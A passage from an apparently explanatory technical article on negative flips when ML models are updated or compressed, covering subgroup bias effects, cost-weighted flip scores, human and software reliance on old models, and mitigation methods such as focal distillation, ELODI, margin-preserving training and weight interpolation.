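| 8-bit fixed-point | 76.46 | 119 | 2,093 |

Some affected classes gained relative to the average and others lost, but the average loss was much larger than the average gain. The smallest counts are weak evidence of a real effect, because testing 1,000 classes at the 5% level would flag about 50 by chance, and 16-bit weights, which hardly changed accuracy, affected 58. The last column probably also includes many images on which the networks were almost evenly split.

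The images whose predictions changed were difficult even before pruning. Uncompressed networks were about 40% accurate on the images affected by the heaviest pruning. In one study, 85 participants judged that 20% of the affected images had wrong or inadequate labels, compared with 9% of the others. They also judged that 44% of the affected images required fine distinctions, such as rock crab versus fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. Some of the apparent losses may therefore come from disputed labels.

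The evidence on whether some groups of people are harmed more than others depends on the measure. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise whether a celebrity was blond. Blond women made up 14% of the training images and blond men only 0.85%. Removing 95% of the networks' weights lowered accuracy from 94.73% to 93.39%. The rate at which the networks wrongly labelled men as blond rose by half, from 0.93% to 1.39%, while the rate for women rose only from 4.12% to 4.38%. Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression amplifies bias against under-represented groups.

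But blond men were the group that was actually rare, and the rate at which the networks missed them rose by about 5 points, from 63% to 68%. For blond women it rose by nearly 8 points, from 19% to 27%. Blond men still lost a larger share of the old successes. The networks had recognised only 37% of them, and lost about 14% of those successes, compared with 10% for blond women.

Hooker and colleagues also suggest a way to find vulnerable cases when nobody has recorded group membership. For each case, they count how many networks give each label before and after compression, then add up the absolute differences. If 28 of 30 networks labelled someone blond before compression and 11 did afterwards, the score is |28 − 11| + |2 − 19| = 34. Reviewers can start with the highest-scoring cases and look for what they have in common.

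### Newer evidence from language models

Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compared ten language models with 50 quantized versions. Even when a model's overall bias score did not change significantly, up to 21% of its responses switched between biased and unbiased. That figure came from conversations in which another language model judged the replies, and on two datasets with fixed answer options it was 13% to 14%. Bias worsened by as much as 18.6% for some social groups and improved by as much as 14.1% for others, so the changes could cancel in the average.

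One reason for such differences is that some groups have more cases near the decision boundary. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) examined sets of almost equally accurate models and found that the disadvantaged group's predictions flipped more often than the advantaged group's in German credit and health data, but less often in census data, so a team can't assume in advance which group will be affected more.

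Rare cases are not always the worst affected. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, compressed three language models of eight or nine billion weights and tested them on PopQA, a set of factual questions sorted by how well known their subjects are. Accuracy remained highest on well-known subjects but usually fell by a larger proportion there. When whole layers making up 5% of Llama were removed, the model lost about 19% of its correct answers on obscure subjects and 38% to 40% on the rest. Perhaps many of the obscure questions it could answer had easily guessed answers. The pattern was less consistent on a second set of questions.

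The paper's formula divides lost answers by all questions, but its results only make sense as shares of the old model's correct answers. Losses reached 99% under heavy compression, which can't be a share of all questions because Llama originally answered only 26% of them correctly. Under mild compression, Llama lost 22% to 35% of its correct answers, or roughly 6% to 9% of all questions.

Wu and colleagues also found that the models' median confidence in newly wrong answers was often between 0.4 and 0.6, even after calibration, which adjusts confidence to match how often answers are right. For a model that is right about a quarter of the time, that is high enough for many of these wrong answers to pass a confidence filter.

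The largest change among dozens of small groups will usually be partly luck, so a team that searches for the worst-affected group should test that group again on new cases. In one compressed Llama, for example, preference for the stereotypical answer fell by 53 points in sentences about secretaries, with a 95% interval from 14 to 78.

### From counts to costs

Negative flips become comparable in harm once each has a cost $c_i$. A simple cost-weighted flip score is

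$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i \in \text{negative flips}} c_i.$$

Imagine that a hospital screens 10,000 people, 200 of whom have a disease. The old model catches 180 of them. A false alarm costs one unit because it requires a follow-up test, and a missed case costs 50. The hospital is considering two updates.

| | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Negative flips | 120 false alarms | 40 missed diseases |
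| Positive flips | 200 false alarms removed | 200 false alarms removed |
| Change in accuracy | +0.8 points | +1.6 points |
| Cost-weighted flip score | 0.012 | 0.2 |
| Net change in total cost | −80 | +1,800 |

Update B has a third as many negative flips and a larger gain in accuracy, but it catches only 140 of the 200 patients. B is worse whenever one missed disease does more harm than three false alarms, so the hospital can reject it without agreeing on the figure of 50.

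So far, a new error costs the same as an old error of the same kind, and on that assumption there is no special reason to worry about flips. The hospital could simply choose the model with the lowest total cost. Flips matter in their own right when someone has adapted to the old model. If $e_i$ is the ordinary cost of an error and $t_i$ the extra cost because someone relied on the old answer, the change in average cost is

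$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_{i \in \text{negative flips}} (e_i + t_i) \;-\; \sum_{i \in \text{positive flips}} e_i\right].$$

### People who relied on the old model

The doctor from the first section, who had stopped checking predictions for elderly patients, shows how large $t_i$ can be. The old system made 50 errors per thousand patients, none of them on elderly patients, so she caught them all if she catches every error in the predictions she checks. If the new system's 20 errors per thousand are all on elderly patients, she catches none of them, and the team's errors rise from 0 to 20 per thousand.

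Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested this effect in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* with CAJA, a game-like platform for studying how people work with an AI adviser. Participants decided whether objects on a production line were defective. In each round, they could accept the adviser's recommendation or work out the answer themselves at a cost, and feedback gradually taught them which objects the adviser got wrong. After 75 rounds, the researchers updated the adviser. When it made new errors on objects where participants had learned to trust it, the team's performance dropped, even though the adviser was now more accurate. Performance improved when the update kept the errors where participants expected them.

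This is direct evidence that a better model can make a team perform worse. However, the task was artificial and participants had no expertise with which to question a bad recommendation, so the size of the drop may be different in a hospital.

An alternative is to accept the incompatible update and tell users what changed. If the doctor in the example learns that the errors now fall on elderly patients, she can check those predictions and trust the rest, and the team's errors return to zero. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* recommends explaining the change when compatibility would sacrifice too much accuracy, but it calls for better techniques rather than presenting a tested remedy. CAJA offers some indirect support, since participants learned one error pattern from feedback and could presumably learn another. But they got feedback every round, whereas a doctor may wait weeks to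 find out whether a patient returns to hospital. A warning is also useful only if the new errors are simple to describe, which 300 flips scattered across unrelated inputs would not be.

Another approach is to protect the cases a particular user sees. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, describe a specialist in facial moles whose cancer-detection system improves from 70% to 90% accuracy overall but drops to 60% on faces. Their method extends Bansal and colleagues' training penalty for new errors by giving extra weight to examples from the user's history. For each user, they plotted accuracy against compatibility and measured the area under the curve. A larger area means losing less accuracy for the same compatibility.

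The average improvement was around 20%. One user gained more than 300%, but the median gain among the ten users in that experiment was about 10%, and three were slightly worse off. The "users" were students whose answers the model predicted, not people who took its advice. The results therefore show that training can favour one person's cases, but not that the person would make better decisions.

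### Software that relied on the old model

A program can't detect that a model has changed and start treating its output more cautiously. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of a finance department that uses optical character recognition (OCR) to read receipts, then searches the text for fake company names such as "Nlke", with a lower-case L in place of the "i". If an updated model reads the name as "Nike", the fraudulent receipt passes.

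They simulated such an update by training a character classifier on a dataset five times as large, with 25% label noise between "i" and "l" and between "o" and "0". Average accuracy rose from 64% to 77%. Accuracy on the lower-case L fell from 77% to 17%, and on the capital Z from 79% to 21%, even though the noise didn't directly involve Z. If errors on different characters are independent, the probability of misreading a word is

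$$1 - \prod_{j} a(c_j),$$

where $a(c_j)$ is the accuracy on its $j$th character. By this formula, the failure rate rose from 55% to 86.4% for "Nlke" and from 49% to 84.6% for "ZUP", a fake version of 7up. These are calculations, not results from a working fraud detector, but they show how a few bad characters can disable a rule that depends on them.

This kind of failure can happen even without noisy data. Srivastava and colleagues point out that an OCR system might start using the likelihood of whole words and "correct" G00gle to Google. That would help most customers but defeat the fraud check. The OCR team would discover the problem before release only if its regression set included the finance department's list of fake names.

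Corrections can also break software that compensates for the old model's mistakes. Suppose the old OCR model always drops the decimal point, so a payment program divides every total by 100. When the new model reads £12.50 correctly, the program pays 12.5 pence. A positive flip in the OCR model has caused a negative flip in the payment system. The OCR model's NFR, BTC and BEC would not reflect this failure, because the new model made no error. To catch it, the team has to run the payment program on both models' outputs and compare the amounts.

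## Training the new model to keep correct decisions

Once a team knows which flips it can't afford, it can try to prevent them during training. The most direct way to state the aim is to set a cap $c$ on negative flips and look for the most accurate model that stays under it:

$$\min_w \; \text{error}(w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{NFR}(w) \le c.$$

Training can't solve this as it stands. It works by following slopes, and a count of flips has no useful slope, because a tiny change in the weights $w$ usually changes no prediction at all. Researchers therefore replace the counts with smooth quantities and turn the cap into a penalty:

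$$\min_w \; L(w) + \lambda F(w).$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary loss, $F$ is a smooth stand-in for negative flips, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily flips are penalised. A team can train with several values of $\lambda$ and keep the most accurate model whose NFR on held-out data is below $c$. Most of the methods below use different choices of $F$, but some make training less random or change the training data instead.

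### Penalising new errors

Bansal and colleagues proposed a penalty they call dissonance. It is the ordinary loss counted a second time, but only on examples that the old model got right:

$$F(w) = \sum_i \mathbf{1}[\text{old model right on } x_i] \; L_i(w).$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An example the old model got right therefore has weight $1 + \lambda$ in training, and one it got wrong has weight 1. The experiments used logistic regression on data about reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk. As $\lambda$ increased, compatibility at first improved with little loss of accuracy, but further improvements came with larger losses.

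The same idea helps deep networks less. When Yan and colleagues used it as a baseline for retraining a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the NFR fell only from 6.44% to 5.72%, and error fell from 30.29% to 29.34%. On iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, the reweighting raised error from 41.06% to 45.47% and the NFR from 7.77% to 11.07%. They found it hard to choose a $\lambda$ that protects old successes without making the network memorise them. The iNaturalist result is consistent with memorisation, because the collection has only about a tenth as many training images per class as ImageNet.

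The penalty also passes on very little information from the old model. If the old model recognised an image of a fox, the penalty reinforces the answer "fox", which is already in the label, but carries no information about how the old model separated foxes from dogs.

### Focal distillation

Distillation passes on more, because the new model learns to imitate the old model's outputs for every class. The obvious drawback is that it also learns the old model's mistakes. Yan and colleagues' focal distillation puts a basic weight $\alpha$ on every training example and an extra weight $\beta$ on those the old model got right:

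$$F(w) = \sum_i \big(\alpha + \beta\,\mathbf{1}[\text{old model right on } x_i]\big) \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert z_i^{\text{new}} - z_i^{\text{old}} \rVert^2,$$

where $z_i$ is the list of logits for example $i$. Take the fox photograph from the first section. The old logits were 4.1 for fox, 3.9 for dog and 1.0 for cat, and the new ones are 4.0, 4.1 and 1.0. Half the squared distance is 0.025. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 5$ the photograph has weight 6, so the penalty is 0.15. If the old model had mislabelled it, the penalty would be 0.025.

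The penalty measures how far the new logits are from the old ones, regardless of whether the answer is right. If a new model raised the fox logit to 9.0 and left the others unchanged, its correct answer would be far more secure, but its penalty would be 72. This helps explain why imitation can reduce accuracy.

The table shows the results for a retrained ResNet-18 on ImageNet, in percent.

| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | NFR | Relative NFR | New error |
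|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (no distillation) | 6.44 | 30.48 | 30.29 |
| 0 | 1 (old successes only) | 5.25 | 23.88 | 31.52 |
| 1 | 0 (ordinary distillation) | 3.90 | 17.96 | 31.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.75 | 12.89 | 30.59 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.35 | 11.06 | 30.47 |
| 1 | 10 | 2.39 | 11.26 | 30.44 |
| 1 | 20 | 6.94 | 29.65 | 33.55 |

The best setting cuts negative flips by almost two thirds and raises error by about 0.2 points. It also brings the NFR well below the noise floor. This is possible because the floor applies to models retrained independently, whereas here the new model learns from its predecessor.

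Distilling only on examples the old model classified correctly does surprisingly poorly, with an NFR of 5.25%. Yan and colleagues explain that the new model has to learn the old one's behaviour from all examples to avoid flips. A dog that the old model mistook for a fox shows where that model's boundary between dogs and foxes was. Without such examples, the new model can draw the boundary elsewhere and misclassify nearby foxes that the old model got right.

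It is less clear how much of the improvement from 3.90% to 2.35% comes from the focus on old successes, because raising $\beta$ also increases the total amount of imitation. Yan and colleagues don't report results for ordinary distillation with a larger $\alpha$. More imitation alone also can't explain the NFR of 6.94% in the last row, since a perfect copy of the old model would have no flips. The very large penalty may have disrupted training.

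Comparing the two models' probabilities instead of their logits worked only when the logits were first divided by a large number, such as 100. With such a large divisor, the method behaves much like matching the logits.

Training the new model to keep the old one's correct decisions reduces accuracy more when the new model should be much better than the old one. When ResNet-50 replaced ResNet-18, focal distillation lowered the NFR from 4.89% to 2.92% but raised the error from 25.85% to 26.53%. By the identity for accuracy changes, positive flips fell from 9.28% to 6.63%, so the method prevented 1.97 points of new mistakes but gave up 2.65 points of corrections. When the old model had also been trained on only half the data, the new model's error rose from 23.81% to 27.90%, which removed about a third of the update's accuracy gain.

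### Averaging several networks

Ensembles can reduce flips without training the new model to imitate the old one. Yan and colleagues built the old model by averaging the logits of 16 ResNet-18 networks, and the new model by averaging those of 16 others. The NFR between the two ensembles was 1.70%, and the relative NFR was 8.85%, so greater accuracy explains only a small part of the drop. Error rates stopped improving after a few networks, but flips continued to fall as the ensembles grew.

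Averaging helps because it divides the covariance of the logits, which measures their chance variation between training runs, by the number of networks. With 16 networks in each of the old and new ensembles, the typical displacement between old and new logits shrinks to a quarter. The NFR fell by a factor of 3.8. A factor of roughly 4 would be expected if images are spread evenly close to the decision boundary, since a displacement a quarter as long carries about a quarter as many of them across.

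Both models have to be ensembles to get the full benefit. If only the new model is an ensemble, of $m$ networks, the covariance of the displacement is $\Sigma_{\text{old}} + \Sigma_{\text{new}}/m$. For two models of the same architecture, this never falls below half its original value, however large $m$ is, so the typical displacement shrinks by at most 29%. A team that adopts ensembles today can therefore expect most of the improvement at the following update, when both models are ensembles.

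The drawback of an ensemble is that each prediction takes more computation. An ensemble of 16 ResNet-18s has 187 million weights, compared with 12 million for a single ResNet-18, and all 16 networks must run on every image.

### One network with an ensemble's stability

Zhao and colleagues designed ELODI, short for Ensemble Logit Difference Inhibition, to get the same stability from one network. It has four steps:

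1. Train eight networks with the new model's architecture on the same data, each with a different seed.
2. Average their logits for each training image.
3. Train a ninth network, starting from new random weights, to match those averages while also learning the labels.
4. Deploy the ninth network and discard the other eight.

The ninth network's loss is 0.2 times the ordinary loss plus 0.8 times the squared differences between its logits and the ensemble's. The second term includes only the ten classes with the highest logits, because the wrong label in a flip is usually one of these. Matching the logits for all 1,000 classes gave nearly the same result.

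A different set of eight seeds would produce almost the same averages, so two independent runs of the procedure have nearly the same target. When ResNet-50 replaced ResNet-18, training both models with ELODI reduced the NFR from 4.30% to 2.11%, close to the 1.95% for full ensembles of eight. The new model's error also fell, from 24.66% to 23.10%. For BERT fine-tuned twice on news articles, the NFR fell from 0.93% to 0.29%.

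The improvement is smaller when the architectures have little in common, because averaging can't remove the difference between their mean logits. The negative flip rate fell from 3.73% to 2.57% for DenseNet-161 and from 3.77% to 2.95% for Swin-Tiny, a vision transformer.

Most of the benefit comes from the ensemble. When Zhao and colleagues kept the ensemble but used ordinary or focal distillation losses at high temperature, the NFR was still only 2.23% and 2.16% respectively. An ensemble of eight different architectures did no better than eight copies of one. Guiding the new ResNet-50 with an ensemble of ResNet-18s gave an NFR of 2.06% but an error of 26.82%, compared with 23.15% with an ensemble of ResNet-50s. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so loosely resembles an ensemble, left the NFR at 4.08%.

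Because ELODI isn't tied to a particular old model, it suits systems that change often. In a chain from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 to ResNet-101, the NFR between any two models was between 2.04% and 2.25%, compared with 3.92% to 4.41% without treatment. Most teams, however, will start with an old model trained in the ordinary way. When the chain started with an untreated ResNet-18, the rates were between 2.25% and 2.98%. Adding a second term that pulls the new logits towards those of the old model lowered all of these rates.

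The extra computation moves from prediction to training. The team has to train eight extra networks, then run them all on every image while it trains the ninth. Computing the eight networks' logits in advance saves time, but it raised the negative flip rate (NFR) from 2.15% to 2.38% in one comparison.

### When the new model has more classes

Focal distillation barely helps when an update adds classes. When Yan and colleagues went from 500 to 1,000 ImageNet classes, it lowered the NFR only from 8.05% to 7.07%. The old model has no logits for the new classes, so its outputs can guide how the new model separates foxes from cats, but not how far the logit for a newly added wolf class should stay below the fox logit for a fox image.

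*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* presents a method for this case. The team keeps the old model, trains a reference model on all the classes in the usual way, and then changes the loss in two ways to train the model it will deploy.

The first change adds a constant $k$ to the logit of every new class during training. If $\Delta_j$ is $k$ for new classes and 0 for old ones, the loss for an image with label $y$ is

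$$L_\Delta = -\log \frac{e^{z_y + \Delta_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + \Delta_j}}.$$

Suppose cat is an old class, dog is a new one and $k$ is 1.5. If a cat photograph has logits of 4.0 for cat and 3.0 for dog, the model already classifies it correctly, but the loss adds $k$ to the dog logit, raising it to 4.5. Training therefore keeps pushing the two logits apart until cat leads by well over 1.5. The team removes $k$ before deployment, and the old class keeps its wider margin.

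The same constant makes training too easy for new classes. If a dog photograph scores 4.0 for cat and 3.0 for dog, the constant raises the dog score to 4.5 during training, so the prediction counts as correct. The deployed model doesn't add the constant, so it will classify the photograph as a cat. The second change is meant to fix this with focal distillation from both the old model and the reference model, which has learned the new classes without the constant.

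The table gives the paper's results for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, in percent. The paper doesn't report the error on new classes, but it follows from the overall error because each half of the classes has the same number of test images.

| Training | Error, old classes | Error, new classes | NFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 28.40 | 37.36 | 9.15 |
| Focal distillation from the old model | 27.73 | 37.65 | 8.09 |
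| ELODI | 27.28 | 36.98 | 7.61 |
| Constant $k$ only | 26.23 | 42.03 | 7.71 |
| Constant $k$ and both teachers | 24.68 | 40.84 | 6.09 |

The full method cuts the NFR by a third and leaves overall error almost unchanged, at 32.76% compared with 32.88% without treatment. But it makes fewer errors on old classes and more on new ones. The paper argues that the method preserves old knowledge without simply sacrificing the new classes. The NFR can't test that claim, because an image of a new class can never be a negative flip, but the calculated error on new classes rises by about 3.5 points. The trade-off was much better when the update also replaced ResNet-18 with ResNet-50. The NFR then fell from 6.14% to 3.79%, and error on new classes rose by only about 0.2 points.

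The paper also reports results without the constant $k$, but these are identical to those for focal distillation from the old model alone. The results therefore don't show how much the second teacher contributes. The researchers used a $k$ of 4 for CIFAR-100 and 1.5 for ImageNet, so each team will have to tune $k$.

Zhao and colleagues report a far larger benefit from ELODI when the number of classes doubled, with the NFR falling from 14.07% to 4.10%. The rate without ELODI looks too high, because with the error rates they give, it implies a relative NFR of about 73%, close to what two unrelated models would produce. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* reports only 6.14% for nominally the same update, and its own version of ELODI lowers that to 4.27%. Since the two rates with ELODI are nearly the same, it is safer to expect a reduction of about a third than one of 70%.

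### Choosing which images to label

A team can also reduce flips by choosing which data to train on. In active learning, the team starts with a few labelled images and a large unlabelled pool, and in each round it pays people to label the images that should help most. Each round produces a new model, so it can cause negative flips. In *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets*, Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024) found that as the training set grew, the negative flip rate between rounds fell on CIFAR-10 but rose on CIFAR-100, although accuracy improved on both. Part of the rise may be because the early models got few images right, which left few correct answers to lose in the first rounds.

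They first ran an idealised experiment in which they knew all the labels and chose new images at random from one cell of the four-outcome table. Choosing images that both models got right gave the lowest NFR, but the new model learned least from them. Choosing images that had just flipped negatively gave some of the highest accuracies and a lower NFR than choosing images both models got wrong.

In practice the labels are unknown, so the RoSE method estimates which images have flipped. It selects the images whose predicted class changed since the last round, then ranks them by a score that tends to be high when a prediction is wrong. It uses a small labelled validation set to decide how many to keep. The team then applies its usual selection rule to that group, such as choosing the images with the least certain predictions. The estimate is imprecise because some of the changed images went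 from one wrong answer to another.

On CINIC-10, a set of 270,000 small images in ten classes, RoSE helped the uncertainty rule most. With about 20,600 labels, accuracy rose from 63.5% to 64.6% and the NFR fell from 10.1% to 8.9%. With a rule that chooses images near the decision boundary, the NFR fell from 9.4% to 8.8%, but accuracy also fell, from 64.6% to 64.3%. On a harder set of 200 classes, RoSE lowered the NFR of one rule in only about a fifth of rounds. The validation images also require extra labelling. For CIFAR-100, this meant 5,000 images, which is 10% of the training set and nearly as many as are labelled in five rounds.

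These gains are modest compared with those from distillation. This is unsurprising because Benkert and colleagues retrained every model from scratch, so every figure still included the noise floor. RoSE changes only the data, so a team could presumably combine it with one of the other methods.

### Limiting churn

Some teams want to limit all changes, not only harmful ones. *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2021) notes that, before a launch, a company may pay people to judge every case where the old and new models disagree, so each unnecessary change costs money.

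They start from the same kind of constrained problem, with a cap on churn in place of the cap on negative flips, and measure churn by how far apart the models' probabilities are. They prove that the best possible classifier under such a cap gives a weighted average of the true class probabilities and the old model's. Distillation leads to the same answer if the training target for each example is

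$$t \times \text{true label} + (1-t) \times \text{old model's probabilities}.$$

For the fox photograph, the old model's probabilities were 54% for fox, 44% for dog and 2% for cat. With $t = 0.5$, the target becomes 77%, 22% and 1%. The team doesn't know in advance which $t$ is right for a given cap, so it tries several and keeps the most accurate model within the cap.

The proof also helps explain a weakness in an earlier method, the anchor loss of Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, which uses the old model's probabilities only where that model's prediction matches the label. Suppose 60% of blurred photographs of a certain kind show a fox and 40% show a dog, and the old model gives exactly those probabilities. With full weight on the old model, the anchor loss sets the target for fox at 60% for photographs labelled fox and at 0% for those labelled dog, where the old model's prediction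 doesn't match the label. The average target for fox is then 0.6 × 60%, or 36%, so the new model switches to dog, which is wrong for most of these photographs. Distillation on all examples keeps the target at 60%. Focal distillation also avoids this flaw, because it adds imitation of the old model to the ordinary loss and leaves the labels unchanged. In this example, both parts of its loss are lowest at 60%.

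In the main experiments, Jiang and colleagues trained an old model on 1,000 examples and a new one on 2,000, and averaged the results over 100 runs. For each method, they reported the lowest churn among settings at least as accurate as plain retraining. On CIFAR-10, churn was 52.0% for plain retraining, 45.8% for the anchor loss and 29.1% for distillation. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the figures were 18.5%, 15.8% and 11.9%. On one tabular dataset, distillation reduced churn from 48% to 2%. This shows a limit of the measure, because it means that a near-copy of the old model was already as accurate as a retrained one.

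With two classes, the negative flip rate (NFR) can be calculated from these results. Churn is $N + P$ and the gain in accuracy is $P - N$, so $N = (\text{churn} - \text{gain})/2$. If accuracy stays the same, reducing churn by nine points reduces the NFR by 4.5 points.

### Compatible embeddings for image search

Backward-compatible training (BCT) trains a new network to produce embeddings that work with the old network's, which is a different problem from preventing negative flips. An image search system stores an embedding for every picture in its gallery and compares each query's embedding with them. A new network's embeddings normally don't match the stored ones, so without BCT the operator has to re-encode the whole gallery before using the new network, which can take weeks or months.

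Backward-compatible training (BCT) places a requirement on the embeddings as a whole and doesn't protect individual decisions. When Yan and colleagues applied BCT to a retrained ResNet-18, the negative flip rate (NFR) was 6.39%, almost the same as the 6.44% without it.

Compatible embeddings also make a new kind of flip possible. *Hot-Refresh Model Upgrades with Regression-Alleviating Compatible Training in Image Retrieval* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2022) studies systems that start using the new network at once and re-encode the gallery while the service is running, so the gallery temporarily holds both old and new embeddings. Suppose someone searches with a photograph of a fox. With their old embeddings, the correct gallery picture has a similarity of 0.70 to the query and a wolf picture has 0.60, so the search succeeds. If the system then re-encodes the wolf picture first and its similarity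 rises to 0.75, the search fails. Accuracy can therefore drop early in the re-encoding, even though it will be higher once the whole gallery has been re-encoded.

Zhang and colleagues' method, RACT, changes the loss to prevent this. Let $s_+$ be the similarity between the new embedding of an image and its own old embedding. For each image $k$ of another class, let $s_k^{\text{old}}$ and $s_k^{\text{new}}$ be the similarities to that image's old and new embeddings. With a scaling constant $\tau$, the compatibility loss is

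$$-\log \frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau} + \sum_k \left( e^{s_k^{\text{old}}/\tau} + e^{s_k^{\text{new}}/\tau} \right)}.$$

Earlier compatible training leaves out the last term. With $\tau = 0.1$, the fox example then has a loss of only 0.31, because 0.70 is already higher than 0.60. Including the re-encoded wolf raises the loss to 1.10, so training pushes the wolf away. To choose which gallery pictures to re-encode first, Zhang and colleagues also run the old embeddings through the new network's classifier and start with those with the least certain predictions.

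RACT can also reduce flips in ordinary classification. When Zhao and colleagues replaced ResNet-18 with ResNet-50, the NFR was 4.30% with neither method, 4.34% with BCT and 3.35% with RACT. But RACT also raised the new model's error by almost two percentage points, so its main use remains search systems with stored embeddings.

### Choosing a method

The table compares the main options for that same change of architecture, using Zhao and colleagues' figures in percent.

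| Treatment | New error | NFR | Relative NFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.66 | 4.30 | 25.00 |
| RACT | 26.56 | 3.35 | 18.08 |
| Focal distillation | 26.53 | 2.92 | 15.78 |
| ELODI | 23.10 | 2.11 | 13.23 |
| Ensembles of eight | 22.44 | 1.95 | 11.80 |

The comparison is a little unfair to focal distillation. Its figures match those published by Yan and colleagues, whose untreated ResNet-50 had an error of 25.85%. Focal distillation therefore lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points, not the 1.9 implied by the table. ELODI and the ensembles also have an advantage because their old models received the same treatment as their new ones.

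Focal distillation is the natural first choice for a routine retraining with the same architecture. It needs only the old model and one training run, and imitating a model that is about as good loses little accuracy. When the architecture changes and the team can't give up any accuracy, ELODI is better if the team has the resources for the extra training. If the old model wasn't trained with ELODI, the team should include the extra loss term that pulls the new model towards the old one. An ensemble is an option where the system makes few predictions or each one takes little compute.

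An old model makes a poor teacher when it is much weaker than its replacement, so a light penalty or ELODI is a better choice when the new model is trained on much more data. When the update adds classes, margin-preserving training has given the best results so far, but the team should set a separate minimum accuracy for the new classes.

A method that lowers accuracy can still be worth using if new errors do enough extra harm. In the previous section's terms, an ordinary error costs $e$ and a new one costs $e + t$. In Yan and colleagues' move to ResNet-50, focal distillation prevented 1.97 negative flips per hundred images and gave up 2.65 corrections. It therefore pays if

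$$1.97\,(e + t) > 2.65\,e, \qquad \text{or} \qquad t > 0.35\,e.$$

The value of $t$ is probably well above that for the doctor who has stopped checking predictions for elderly patients, but it may not be for a photo collection whose owner corrects labels by hand.

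## Combining the old and new models after training

The methods in the previous section usually require retraining to change the balance between accuracy and flips. A team that already has a new model can instead combine it with the old one. Some methods merge the two networks or their outputs, and others choose which model's answer to use for each input. Most of them keep the old model running, so they save computation during training but use more for each prediction.

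### Averaging the weights

Backward Compatible Weight Interpolation (BCWI) merges two networks into one. In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues take a weighted average of each weight $\theta$:

$$\theta_{\text{BCWI}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{old}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{new}}.$$

If a weight is 0.8 in the old network and 0.4 in the new one, averaging them with a share of $\alpha = 0.3$ for the old weight gives 0.52. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 restores the old model, and setting it to 0 leaves the new one unchanged. The team deploys only the averaged network, so each prediction takes the same amount of computation as before.

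The two networks need the same architecture, and their internal units must be aligned. Two networks can compute the same function with their units in a different order, and averaging them unit by unit would then mix unrelated features. A shared starting point helps to keep the units aligned, but a shared pretrained model may not keep the networks close enough. Schumann and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on 1,000 requests to a virtual assistant to produce the old model, then trained on 1,500 requests in two runs, one starting from the pretrained RoBERTa and the other from the old model. Both runs reached equally low loss, but the run from the pretrained RoBERTa ended up three times as far from the old model as the other run did. Averages between its weights and the old model's had high loss and low accuracy. BCWI therefore uses a new model fine-tuned from the old model's weights, on the old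 and new data together.

After training, the team tries several values of $\alpha$ on a development set and looks for one that keeps the new model's accuracy with as few flips as possible. Each trial only requires averaging the models and running a test, so the team can also raise $\alpha$ after release if users complain about new errors.

The table gives results, in percent, for three classification tasks in which the update added training data: assistant requests (MASSIVE), banking requests (Banking77) and news articles (AG News). Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a training penalty on changes to weights that were important to the old model's performance.

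| New model | MASSIVE accuracy | MASSIVE NFR | Banking77 accuracy | Banking77 NFR | AG News accuracy | AG News NFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from pretrained weights | 83.4 | 3.3 | 86.2 | 3.0 | 88.0 | 3.4 |
| Trained from the old model | 83.2 | 2.8 | 86.3 | 1.6 | 88.3 | 2.4 |
| EWC | 83.3 | 1.6 | 86.1 | 1.2 | 87.9 | 1.6 |
| BCWI | 83.4 | 1.4 | 85.5 | 0.8 | 88.0 | 1.5 |

Schumann and colleagues report that BCWI reduces negative flips by up to three times compared with training from the pretrained weights, and by between 1.6 and 2 times compared with training from the old model. On Banking77, most of the improvement came from starting with the old model, and averaging the weights lost 0.8 of the 3.5 points of accuracy that the update had gained. EWC does nearly as well, but it takes almost twice as long to train and needs a new run for each penalty strength.

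BCWI is less reliable when an update adds classes. The old model was not trained on them, so accuracy on the new classes quickly drops to zero once the old weights dominate the average. When MASSIVE grew from 47 to 60 kinds of request, BCWI lowered the NFR from 2.4% to 1.4% but also lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 83.2%. When AG News grew from three topics to four, no value of $\alpha$ that kept the target accuracy gave fewer negative flips than training from the pretrained weights.

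A variant called FisherBCWI gives more influence to the old weights that matter most. It estimates the importance $F$ of each old weight from the average squared slope of the log-probability of the right label, and computes

$$\theta = \frac{\alpha F\,\theta_{\text{old}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{new}}}{\alpha F + (1-\alpha)}.$$

For the weight above, an importance of 5 moves the average from 0.52 to 0.67, close to the old value, and an importance of 0.1 moves it to 0.42. In the experiments with added data, the NFR fell from 0.8% to 0.6% on Banking77 but rose from 1.4% to 2.0% on MASSIVE.

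SoupBCWI helped more consistently. It fine-tunes several new models from the old one with different seeds, averages their weights, and then averages the result with the old weights. With four new models, the negative flip rate on MASSIVE fell from 1.4% to 0.9%, and the improvement over plain BCWI was significant in four of six tests. This setup requires four training runs but still produces a single network to deploy.

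### Mixing the outputs with a gate

When the architecture changes, the weights no longer correspond, but both models still produce one logit per class. Lai, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Prediction Backward-Compatibility in NLP Model Upgrade with Gated Fusion*, combine these logits with a gate, a small network that decides for each input how far to trust the new model:

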